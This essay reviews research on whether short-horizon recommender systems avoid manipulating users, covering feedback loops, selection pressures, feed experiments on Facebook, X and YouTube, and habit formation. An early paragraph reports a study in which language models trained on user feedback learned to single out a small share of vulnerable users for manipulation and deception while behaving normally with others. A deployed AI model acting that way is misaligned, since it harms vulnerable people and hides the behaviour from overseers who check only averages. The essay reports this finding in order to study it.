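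The closest parallel to the profiling phase comes from chatbots. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The users' vulnerability was again an assumption, but the learner was a language model instead of a small table. A company that looked only at average behavior could easily miss manipulation of such a small group.

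## Does a short horizon prevent manipulation?

The basic case for keeping recommenders myopic is that training can't reinforce a plan whose benefits all come later if it never credits an action with its later consequences. A myopic recommender would therefore not learn the polarizing strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans found, because that strategy loses clicks at first. A short horizon also means engineers don't have to list every manipulative strategy in advance. Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to assign the right reward to every possible strategy in the real world, so they propose managing what a system has an incentive to do.

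A myopic recommender still affects its users, and it would perform better over time if it made them easier to please. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive "hidden" because it exists, but the learner would not learn to act on it more often than by chance, even with unlimited training. In their paper on defining manipulation, Carroll and colleagues distinguish hiding an incentive from removing it. Preventing the system from affecting users at all, for example, would remove it. A hidden incentive can start to influence the system if a process outside the training rewards the later benefits. Users can also change when there is no incentive to change them.

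### Feedback loops without planning

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study users who come to like what they click on. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and the probability of a click is p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). For an item that clicks reinforce, each click raises μ by a small amount δ, and each showing without a click lowers it by δ. The average change per showing is therefore

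δ(2p − 1).

Interest in an item tends to grow if a click is more likely than not, and to shrink otherwise. With δ = 0.01, about 500 showings raise the chance of a click from 62% to 98% on the average path. If the chance starts at 38%, the same number of showings lowers it to about 2%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the system keeps showing a user an item forever, the user's interest in it will eventually rise or fall past any limit. The main condition is that interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. The condition fails if people get bored and their interest drifts back towards a stable level.

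In a simulated feed that showed five of 100 items at a time, a short horizon changed the user's interests more slowly than a long one, but didn't prevent the change. One recommender had exact data on the user's current interests and always showed the five items that ranked highest, without planning ahead. The feed and the user's strongest interests still narrowed quickly to five items. Another recommender chose the items whose appeal grew fastest, which maximizes clicks in the long run, and it drove interests to extremes faster. Even random recommendations slowly drove interests to extremes.

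A recommender can shift users' opinions without learning. In simulations from *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, a fixed set of recommendations moved the distribution of opinions substantially towards the recommended ones. The recommendations also influenced people who didn't click on them, through neighbors whose opinions had moved.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, directly compared short and long horizons. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The long-horizon recommender, trained with reinforcement learning, concentrated users' preferences in one small region. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but much less.

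Real platforms have feedback loops too, although a lasting change in a feed does not necessarily mean that users' tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on a large short-video platform. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed an existing interest in celebrity content and that the recommender then supplied more of it. The recommender had updated its estimate of what viewers wanted, which required no plan to influence them.

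### Influence that pays immediately

A short horizon still allows any influence that raises the immediate reward, such as clickbait. It can also preserve influence from other sources. If a friend has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even a system with a one-step horizon will keep showing him conspiracy theories, because he now scores them at 100.

Carroll and colleagues give another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition. Even a fully myopic assistant would do so, because Derek approves at the time.

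A ranking can also influence choices within a single screen. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin et al., 2022) simulates people choosing between three ways to travel. One is fast and expensive, one is slow and cheap, and the third is a little slower and a little more expensive than the cheap one. When people see each option alone, they like the fast one best. If the fast option comes first in the list, they click on 25.6% of the options, and half of the clicks go to the fast one. If the two slow options come first, the third option makes the cheap one look better by comparison. The click rate rises to 26.4%, and the fast option's share of clicks falls to 24%.

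To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues first show every document to each simulated user by itself. The documents with the highest click probabilities are that user's favorites. They then compare a ranking with one that follows these initial preferences. If C is the share of displayed documents that users click on and F is the share of clicks that go to favorites, the manipulation score of a list is

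exp[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F) + (C − C₀)/(C + C₀)],

where C₀ and F₀ are the values for the initial-preference ranking, and any negative term counts as zero. A score of 1 means the list neither gained clicks nor diverted them from favorites.

Their larger test used 35,000 queries from a web search dataset, with a model trained on search logs in place of users. Each ranking arranged five documents:

| Ranking | Documents clicked | Clicks that went to favorites | Manipulation score |
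|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial preferences | 19.6% | 83.8% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM, which scores each document separately | 20.1% | 74.7% | 1.12 |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% | 1.14 |
| The order that gets the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% | 1.38 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives a rough count of clicks on favorites. Per 100 documents shown, clicks on favorites fall from about 16 under the first ranking to 13 under the last, while clicks on other documents rise from about 3 to 10. So the extra clicks came entirely from documents that users had not initially favored, and no ranking used a horizon longer than the current screen.

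"Manipulation" is a strong word for this, because a person may be glad to have clicked on something other than an initial favorite, and a good recommender should sometimes cause that. The test shows that the order changed users' choices, but it doesn't show that the order changed what they would want later. All the users were simulated, although Zhu and colleagues describe some of their findings as being about real users.

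### How selection brings the incentive back

After training a model, companies usually tune its settings, retrain it on new data and keep the versions that do best in experiments. Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding such a process on top of training can reveal an incentive that stays hidden under training alone.

Their test is a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

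| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. In a feed, this would be like showing an article that gets fewer clicks today but makes the reader click more tomorrow. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, because defecting always gives the higher immediate reward, and an agent passes the test if it defects. Agents trained with a discount factor of 0 almost always passed.

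The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Here it ranked the copies by their reward on the last step of each interval.

Agents now often learned to cooperate. With an interval of ten steps, a copy that cooperates throughout gets 0 on the last step, and one that defects throughout gets −0.5. Selection therefore favors the cooperator, although each copy's own training pushes it towards defecting. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection.

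Some agents failed even when selection took place after every step. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it benefits from its own earlier choice. The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner with no outer process. Krueger and colleagues also tested a Q-learning agent that had a discount factor of 0 and could not observe its previous choice. Because the agent usually repeated itself, it was mostly comparing cooperation after cooperation, worth 0, with defection after defection, worth −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time. It did so only when given a specially chosen starting point, and otherwise always learned to defect.

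A toy news recommender gave similar results. Showing an article increased users' interest in that type of article, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Every ten steps, population-based training copied the recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner than those trained without it, and they also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, they still caused more change, but only above 60% accuracy. Some change occurred even without selection, because the researchers built it into the environment.

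Population-based training copies a model's learned parameters directly, so it is a more powerful selector than a company that chooses between a few versions each month, but the logic is similar. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that repeatedly retraining a myopic system and selecting it on long-term metrics is equivalent to reinforcement learning under mild assumptions. The effective horizon is then the longest one in the metrics. For example, if Pinterest kept repeating its month-long comparisons, its home feed would have an effective horizon of about a month, even if the model predicted only immediate reactions.

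Old data can have a similar effect, because a myopic model can learn much of a planner's behavior from its logs. In another simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a recommender that planned up to 20 rounds ahead had a higher click rate than one that followed users' initial interests (38.6% against 36.3%), but only 28% of its clicks went to initial favorites, compared with 67%. They then trained an ordinary, myopic click predictor on a mixture of both systems' logs. With access to users' recent clicks, it reached a click rate of 38.3%, with 32% of its clicks going to favorites, and it changed users' preferences about 70% as much as the planner did.

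Krueger and colleagues propose a fix called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any investment a learner makes benefits the next one. In the game, this reduced cooperation to near the level without selection, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations and very frequent selection. In the news recommender, it made no significant difference to how much users changed. They think the method is unsuitable there because the groups of users become less alike, and a policy that suits one group may not suit another.

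Context swapping would also conflict with how companies measure long-run effects. In a long holdout experiment, each version's results include whatever effect it has had on its users, so a version that had made its users form a habit would score better.

### Why an incentive and a side effect need different remedies

Shortening the horizon reduces what the system gains from changing people. It does nothing about the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which the recommender gains nothing from the change. As Carroll and colleagues point out in their paper on manipulation, a system with no incentive to manipulate people may still behave manipulatively by accident.

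Removing an incentive to manipulate users requires changing the reward and every process that selects the system. Setting the discount factor to 0 is not enough if the launch decision depends on next month's visits. Side effects require a remedy that changes what people see or limits how far they change. Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a supply of new items that grows at least linearly with time. In their simulation, these measures stopped the drift for some algorithms, but not for the recommender that always showed the user's current favorites. New items may help less in practice than in the model, because many of them can cover the same subject, such as a single conspiracy theory.

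The cap on preference change in *Constructive Alignment* would apply whatever caused the change, so it could limit a feed that optimized for immediate enjoyment and gradually moved people towards short, fast, highly stimulating videos. But a cap can also block welcome changes. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer having no incentive to change them, since people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

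### What myopia costs

A myopic recommender can serve people badly because it ignores whether they will stay. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, whom the system can't tell apart at first. Type A likes the first category of content 95% of the time and the second 79% of the time. Type B likes the first 10% of the time and the second 81% of the time. Users leave as soon as they see something they dislike.

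The myopic policy picks the second category because it has an 80% chance of pleasing a random user, compared with 52.5% for the first. A user who likes each item with probability p enjoys p/(1 − p) items on average before leaving. Averaged over users, that is about 4.0 enjoyable items for the second category and 9.6 for the first. The paper proves that in other cases the myopic policy can be worse than the best one by any factor.

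But the better average hides a large loss for half the users. Type A's total rises from 3.8 items to 19, while type B's falls from 4.3 to 0.1. In this example, optimizing over a longer horizon improves the total by driving away the users who are harder to keep.

Myopic systems can also drive creators away. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (2020) considers creators who leave if they don't attract enough users. In one example, a myopic system sends six users to the creators they like best, in groups of three, two and one. Each creator needs two users, so the creator with only one leaves. A system that looked at least two periods ahead would move two users to creators they liked almost as much, and all three creators would stay. In a second example, nine of twelve users prefer a creator who needs more than nine. The myopic system sends all nine there, the creator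 leaves, and those users get nothing afterwards.

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues shows why it is hard to measure the disadvantage of myopia from engagement alone. The myopic recommender's total engagement was 5.71, about 24% below the 7.49 for reinforcement learning. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the users' original preferences, the myopic recommender got 1.99 and reinforcement learning got −0.08, meaning its recommendations were slightly worse than having no value to those users. The researchers designed the environment so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real platforms.

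## Have deployed recommenders measurably changed what users want?

Simulated users change because researchers program them to, but it is harder to tell why real users' recorded behavior changes. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly six million YouTube commenters across 349 channels. People who had commented on the less extreme "alt-lite" channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, point out that researchers can't use this pattern to separate the algorithm's role from that of users' own preferences.

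Suppose one of these commenters watched mild videos in January and extreme ones by December. The recommendations may have changed what he wanted. His views may also have shifted for reasons unrelated to YouTube, such as an election or a new group of friends. He may have liked extreme videos all along, and the recommender took a few months to detect this. Or his tastes may have stayed the same while the videos he was offered changed, because creators made more extreme ones or the site ranked them higher.

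A change in what a user watches is an induced preference change only if the user now wants something they would not have wanted without the recommender's choices. Discovery, where the recommender shows users something that already suited their tastes, is the hardest alternative to rule out because the recommender also causes the new viewing in that case, and the viewing may last.

### What each method can separate

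A holdout experiment controls for outside causes. An election, for example, affects both groups of users, so it can't explain a difference between them. But the groups also see different items, and people can click only on what they see, so a difference in clicks may not reflect a difference in what they want. Google's study of ads blindness avoided this problem by showing everyone identical pages at the end. It is good evidence that a deployed system changed how its users respond, although the change was in their willingness to click on ads, not in their interests.

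Researchers can also alter people's feeds and survey them outside the feed. Unlike clicks, survey answers don't depend on what is on the screen, so they are better evidence about the person. However, the large published experiments have mostly measured political opinions, not what people want to watch.

Automated accounts follow a fixed rule and have no tastes to change, so any change in what they see comes from the platform. Liu and colleagues review several YouTube studies that used such accounts, and the results are mixed. One study used 100,000 accounts and concluded that the recommender directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content. Another found that recommendations became only slightly more extreme as an account followed them.

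Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the viewing histories of real people, then had the accounts follow recommendations according to preset rules. On average, the accounts watched less partisan content than the people whose histories they had been given, according to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. Ribeiro, a co-author who had also led the study of commenters, said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

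This suggests that users' own choices accounted for much of the partisan viewing at the time. It doesn't show where their preferences came from, and years of earlier recommendations could have helped shape them.

The remaining method is to fit a model of users to a platform's logs. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed using such a model to forecast, before a new recommender launches, how it would shift users' preferences. But logs record clicks, and clicks can change differently from opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* illustrates this with a simple model in which a person's new opinion after a click is a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended item's position. Without a click, the average excludes the item.

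In an example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and no influence from friends, a neutral person (0 on a scale from −1 to 1) receives only items at position 1. If they click on everything, their opinion moves to about 0.29 while their logged clicks stay steady. If they then notice the drift and stop clicking, their opinion returns to 0. An analyst who equated clicks with preferences would miss the shift in the first case and mistake the return to neutral for a loss of interest in the second.

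### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta staff ran joint experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing mostly like-minded sources makes people more extreme. For three months, Facebook lowered the ranking of content from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's politics. These sources then supplied 36% of what treated users saw, compared with 54% in the control group.

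Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

Treated users engaged less with like-minded content in total because they saw less of it, but they were more likely to engage with each like-minded post they saw. Total engagement and the engagement rate would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether their interest had risen or fallen.

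Two related experiments changed the feed in other ways. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, summarizes a test of chronological feeds on both platforms, in which people saw more political and untrustworthy content. The other, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds for three months, which greatly reduced the political news they saw. Andrew Guess led both studies, and his policy school, Princeton SPIA (2023), reports that neither changed political polarization or individual attitudes.

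Drawing partly on these results, Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on broad attitudes over one to six months are usually no larger than 0.05 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect it reliably. Even the experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects more than twice that size.

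Narrow outcomes are easier to change than general well-being. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but found it quite difficult to improve their general well-being. Hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on well-being.

### From recommendations to choices to opinions

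Liu and colleagues tried to observe each step between a recommendation and a change of opinion. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. Some got a balanced menu, with two videos from each side, and others got a slanted one, in which three of the four were on the same side as the video they had just watched. A fourth experiment gave people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. In all, 8,883 people took part, and viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes.

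The slanted menu raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. Someone picking videos at random would also have shifted by about 12 points, because the menu was different. The change in supply is therefore enough to explain the change in viewing, without any change in taste. People did have existing tastes, since with either menu, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

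Opinions hardly moved, although the three menu experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one minimum-wage study, where the slanted menu made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The choice of first video had larger effects on moderates, so the surveys could detect persuasion.

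Liu and colleagues also found that the real recommendations they collected from YouTube did not grow more extreme from one video to the next. They began these studies in 2021, after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and acknowledge that earlier versions may have behaved differently.

### Two experiments that found effects on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension with a language model to identify political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added extra ones to others'. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the study, which consisted of three days of ordinary use followed by a week of altered feeds.

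On a 100-degree scale, people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The margins of error were wide, and the first effect could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Northeastern Global News reports effects of about two degrees in each direction for the version published in *Science* in 2025.

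Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey the day after the experiment ended. That survey was too early to show whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

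| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

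An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations when the algorithm was switched on, more than twice the usual upper limit that Cunningham and colleagues report. The choice of questions may be one reason, since Hodler's university, St.Gallen, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

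The accounts that people followed help explain why switching the algorithm off did not reverse its effect. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organizations. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off did not significantly change whom they followed. The new follows also changed what later appeared in people's feeds. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the chronological feed.

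Choosing to follow an account reflects what someone wants more directly than an opinion about Ukraine does. But it doesn't show whether the algorithm created a taste for conservative activists or introduced people to activists they would have liked anyway. The shift in opinions is harder to explain as people discovering things they already liked, because both groups were asked the same questions.

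The people who switched may also be unrepresentative. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and they were older and more educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who avoid algorithmic feeds may react to them differently in ways the survey didn't record. The effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

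Neither experiment shows that X's recommender learned to change opinions because doing so increased its reward. A ranking formula that favored conservative posts for any reason, including the preferences of the platform's owner, could have produced the same shift as a side effect.

### Six months on three platforms

Most of these experiments lasted weeks, but *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports one that ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people. A browser extension applied one of five new rankings to each treated person's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. One ranking added news from credible sources, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts while demoting insults and outrage.

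On average, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

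Nothing in the longer study suggests that weekly effects add up. At the rate Piccardi and colleagues measured, 2.11 degrees in one week, six months would have produced a change of about 55 degrees, though this comparison is rough because the two teams changed different things. Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the full effect, because users typically adjust to a platform change within about three months. Adjustment that fast seems more plausible for habits on a platform than for a political identity formed over decades.

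### How much the null results rule out

A small effect after three months is compatible with very different effects later. The two invented cases below give effects in standard deviations and assume that each effect approaches its limit along the same kind of curve that Google found for ads. The fast effect gets most of the way to its limit in the first month or two, while the slow one takes years.

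| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast effect with a limit of 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Slow effect with a limit of 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

A three-month experiment can't tell these apart and would probably detect neither. Experiments that remove something also tend to study people who have often used the platform for years, and the results from X suggest that three months of a different feed may not undo any influence that has already happened.

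A small average effect can also include large effects on a few people. If one user in twenty moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would be 0.05 standard deviations. Several platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that they often saw large differences between countries, age groups, or heavy and light users, while others thought most changes affected people in similar proportions. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant differences by ideology, political knowledge or digital literacy, but such broad categories could miss a small vulnerable group.

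These experiments also don't measure how creators adapt. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would have a reason to post more constructive content and users who had become less polarized would share less polarizing content. By the same reasoning, individual-level tests could underestimate the harm from a bad ranking.

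Some of the changes were also small in practice. Political posts make up about 7% of what the median American user sees on Facebook, and a little over half of those come from like-minded sources. Cutting posts from those sources by a third therefore removes only about one political post per hundred items in the feed, along with many non-political ones.

The null results still count against claims of large, fast effects. Zeynep Tufekci argued in 2018, as Liu and colleagues note, that YouTube was radicalizing billions of people. If ordinary recommendations could do that within weeks, we would expect deliberately slanted recommendations, or three months with far less like-minded content, to visibly change the average person. The evidence fits better with modest effects that depend on the content, the platform and the kind of opinion, though it is much less informative about slow changes in taste.

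### The missing experiment

All these studies changed the contents or order of a feed, but none changed the recommender's optimization horizon. No public experiment appears to have randomly varied that horizon and then measured users' preferences. Pinterest's video experiment compared a longer horizon with a myopic ranker, but it measured only users' activity.

The missing experiment would randomly assign people to recommenders with the same catalogue, reward and type of model, but different horizons. It would need at least three horizons, such as the next reaction, the next day and the next few months, because an incentive to influence users can appear at a medium horizon and disappear at a longer one. Each recommender would have to learn only from its own users. Otherwise the myopic one could learn to imitate the others from their logs, as happened in Zhu and colleagues' simulation. The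 company would also have to stop using retention to choose between versions during the study, because selecting for retention would lengthen the myopic recommender's effective horizon.

To measure tastes, the researchers would ask everyone at the start to sample and rate a fixed set of items. Participants would rate the items again every few months, on a page that no recommender controlled. Because they would already know the items, a changed rating would be hard to explain as discovery. At the end, all the groups would spend a month or two on the same feed, as in Google's ad study, to see whether their choices still differed. The researchers would also ask people whether they were glad their tastes had changed.

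If longer horizons mainly reduce clickbait, people in the long-horizon groups should be more satisfied, but their ratings of familiar items should change about as much as everyone else's. If the long-horizon recommenders have learned to gain engagement by changing what people want, those ratings should move further than in the myopic group, towards content that keeps people using the app. That difference should also persist on the shared feed.

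Such a study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between two groups takes about 17,000 completed surveys in each. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. With the same dropout rate, each group would have to start with almost 80,000 people, although adjusting for earlier answers would reduce that number. Assigning whole countries or language communities instead of individuals would let creators respond to the new objective, but the estimates would be much less precise because there would be so few units to compare.

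A platform could run this experiment more easily than anyone else. An independent team could try a smaller version with an extension like the one Stray and colleagues built, which recorded 84 million engagement actions in six months. But their extension received only the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected, and it worked only on desktop computers. A long-horizon ranker with so little control over what people saw might not change their tastes, even if the same objective would do so on a full platform.

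## Does maximizing retention reward companies for forming habits?

A person can form a habit of opening an app each morning without any change in their tastes or opinions. The habit produces return visits, and a company that maximizes retention counts each one. How much the company gains depends on how long the habit lasts and how far ahead the company looks.

### What a habit is worth to a company

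Economists model habit with a habit stock, the accumulated effect of past use that raises present use. Each use adds to the stock, which shrinks over time. Take these invented numbers:

- The stock next period is 0.8 times the sum of the present stock and present use.
- Each unit of stock adds 0.1 units to use.

Suppose a new feature gets someone to use an app for one extra unit of time today. The stock next period is then 0.8 higher, which raises use by 0.08. That additional use also feeds the stock, so in the following period the stock is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.08) = 0.704 higher and use is about 0.07 higher. From then on, each effect is 0.88 times the previous one. If the company values a unit of use at 1 when it happens and has a discount factor of γ, the extra unit today is worth

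1 + 0.08γ/(1 − 0.88γ).

| Discount factor | Value of one extra unit of use today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.75 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 |

A company's patience can therefore change which feature it builds. Suppose autoplay would add 1 unit of use today and add to the habit stock, while a better search page would add 1.2 units today without forming a habit. A company with a discount factor below about 0.78 would choose the search page, and a more patient one would choose autoplay.

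This calculation doesn't include the user's welfare. The same numbers could apply to an app for practicing the piano or a feed of strangers arguing. In both cases, a more patient company gains more by forming the habit.

Nearly every company is patient in financial terms. A discount rate of 5% a year equals a discount factor of about 0.997 per three weeks. Companies behave impatiently mostly because they measure short-term results, as when they approve a feature after a two-week test or train a model on reactions within one session. A company that switches to measuring retention over several months will count more of the use that comes from habit.

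A recommender can also strengthen habits without optimizing for future engagement. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated users who act partly from habit and partly by planning. Their engagement-maximizing recommender learned only which items users accepted. When most of the content was highly addictive, users mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards too often. When most of it was not, they gradually left the platform for healthier activities. The researchers set how addictive the content was, so the simulation doesn't measure how common such habits are, but it shows that shortening a recommender's horizon would not be enough to prevent them.

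### Users who see the habit coming

Forming a habit can be part of a sensible plan. Someone who takes up running may know that in a year they will feel restless on days without a run, and may want that. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) applies this reasoning to addictive goods. Its rational addict follows a consistent plan to maximize utility over time, taking into account how present consumption will affect later wants.

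Becker and Murphy define a strong addiction as one in which past consumption has a large effect on present consumption. A small change can then grow instead of fading. In the model above, if each unit of stock added 0.3 units to use instead of 0.1, each later effect would be 1.04 times the previous one. A single week of slightly heavier or lighter use would then move later use steadily further in the same direction. Becker and Murphy expect people to end strong addictions by stopping abruptly because of this instability.

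The theory predicts that people who foresee their habits will cut back on a good as soon as they learn its price will rise, because a habit they build now will cost more to satisfy later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this prediction was very fragile. It then tested the prediction using cigarette tax increases that US states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found strong evidence that smokers cut back in advance.

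A company gains less from a harmful habit if its users are this farsighted. A feature that would make their evenings miserable a year from now would put some of them off today, so the company would lose some use now to gain use later. Two further assumptions weaken this protection.

One is inattention. People may choose as if their habit will stay as strong as it is now, even if they would predict otherwise when asked. They then don't limit their use today, so the company gains the later use without losing present use.

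The other is a self-control problem: people use more in the moment than they would have chosen beforehand. Let x be use, s the habit stock and u(x, s) the value the person places on that use in advance. When the time comes, the person acts as if the value were u(x, s) + mx, where m is the strength of the temptation. A person who knows that m is above zero may want to restrict their later choices, for example with a time limit they can't easily switch off. In Becker and Murphy's theory, m is zero and people are fully attentive.

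### An experiment on phone use

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit, inattention and self-control in one experiment. In the spring of 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use. An app on participants' Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers' later figures for "social media" cover all six, including ordinary web browsing. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day across the six.

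To measure habit, the researchers paid a random quarter of participants to cut back for three weeks, at $2.50 for each hour they saved.

| Period | Reduction in daily use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| The three weeks with payments | 56 minutes (39%) |
| The next three weeks | 19 minutes |
| The three weeks after that | 12 minutes (8%) |

The payments had stopped by the second row, so the remaining effect suggests that using the apps less had weakened the habit.

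Participants learned about the payments three weeks before they began. According to the researchers' model, fully attentive users would have cut their phone use by about 16 minutes a day during the wait. In the second half of the wait, participants cut it by only about 2 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. Yet they predicted fairly accurately how much less they would use their phones after the payments ended, so they seem to have known about the habit without acting on it.

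We can use these results to roughly estimate what a habit is worth to a company outside the invented example. The model's equation for the habit stock has the same form as the one above, but each period lasts three weeks. By its estimates, an extra minute of daily use in one period leads to about 0.34 extra minutes in the next and 0.22 in the one after that. A company that counted only the first three weeks would value the extra minute at 1, while one that counted nine weeks would value it at 1.56. If the effect kept fading at the same rate, a company with no cut-off would value it at about 1.96.

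The experiment only reduced use, so this estimate assumes that habits grow the same way they shrink. The researchers measured use in minutes, so the results also don't show how habit affects the number of days people open an app, which is closer to what most retention metrics count.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Using it was optional and unpaid, but 89% tried it, and 78% kept limits that actually restricted them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People without a self-control problem would have little reason to pay for a restriction on themselves.

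### Where the 31% estimate comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. They calculated this figure by combining the experiment's two treatments in their model. They did not observe any group cutting back by that amount because it was no longer tempted.

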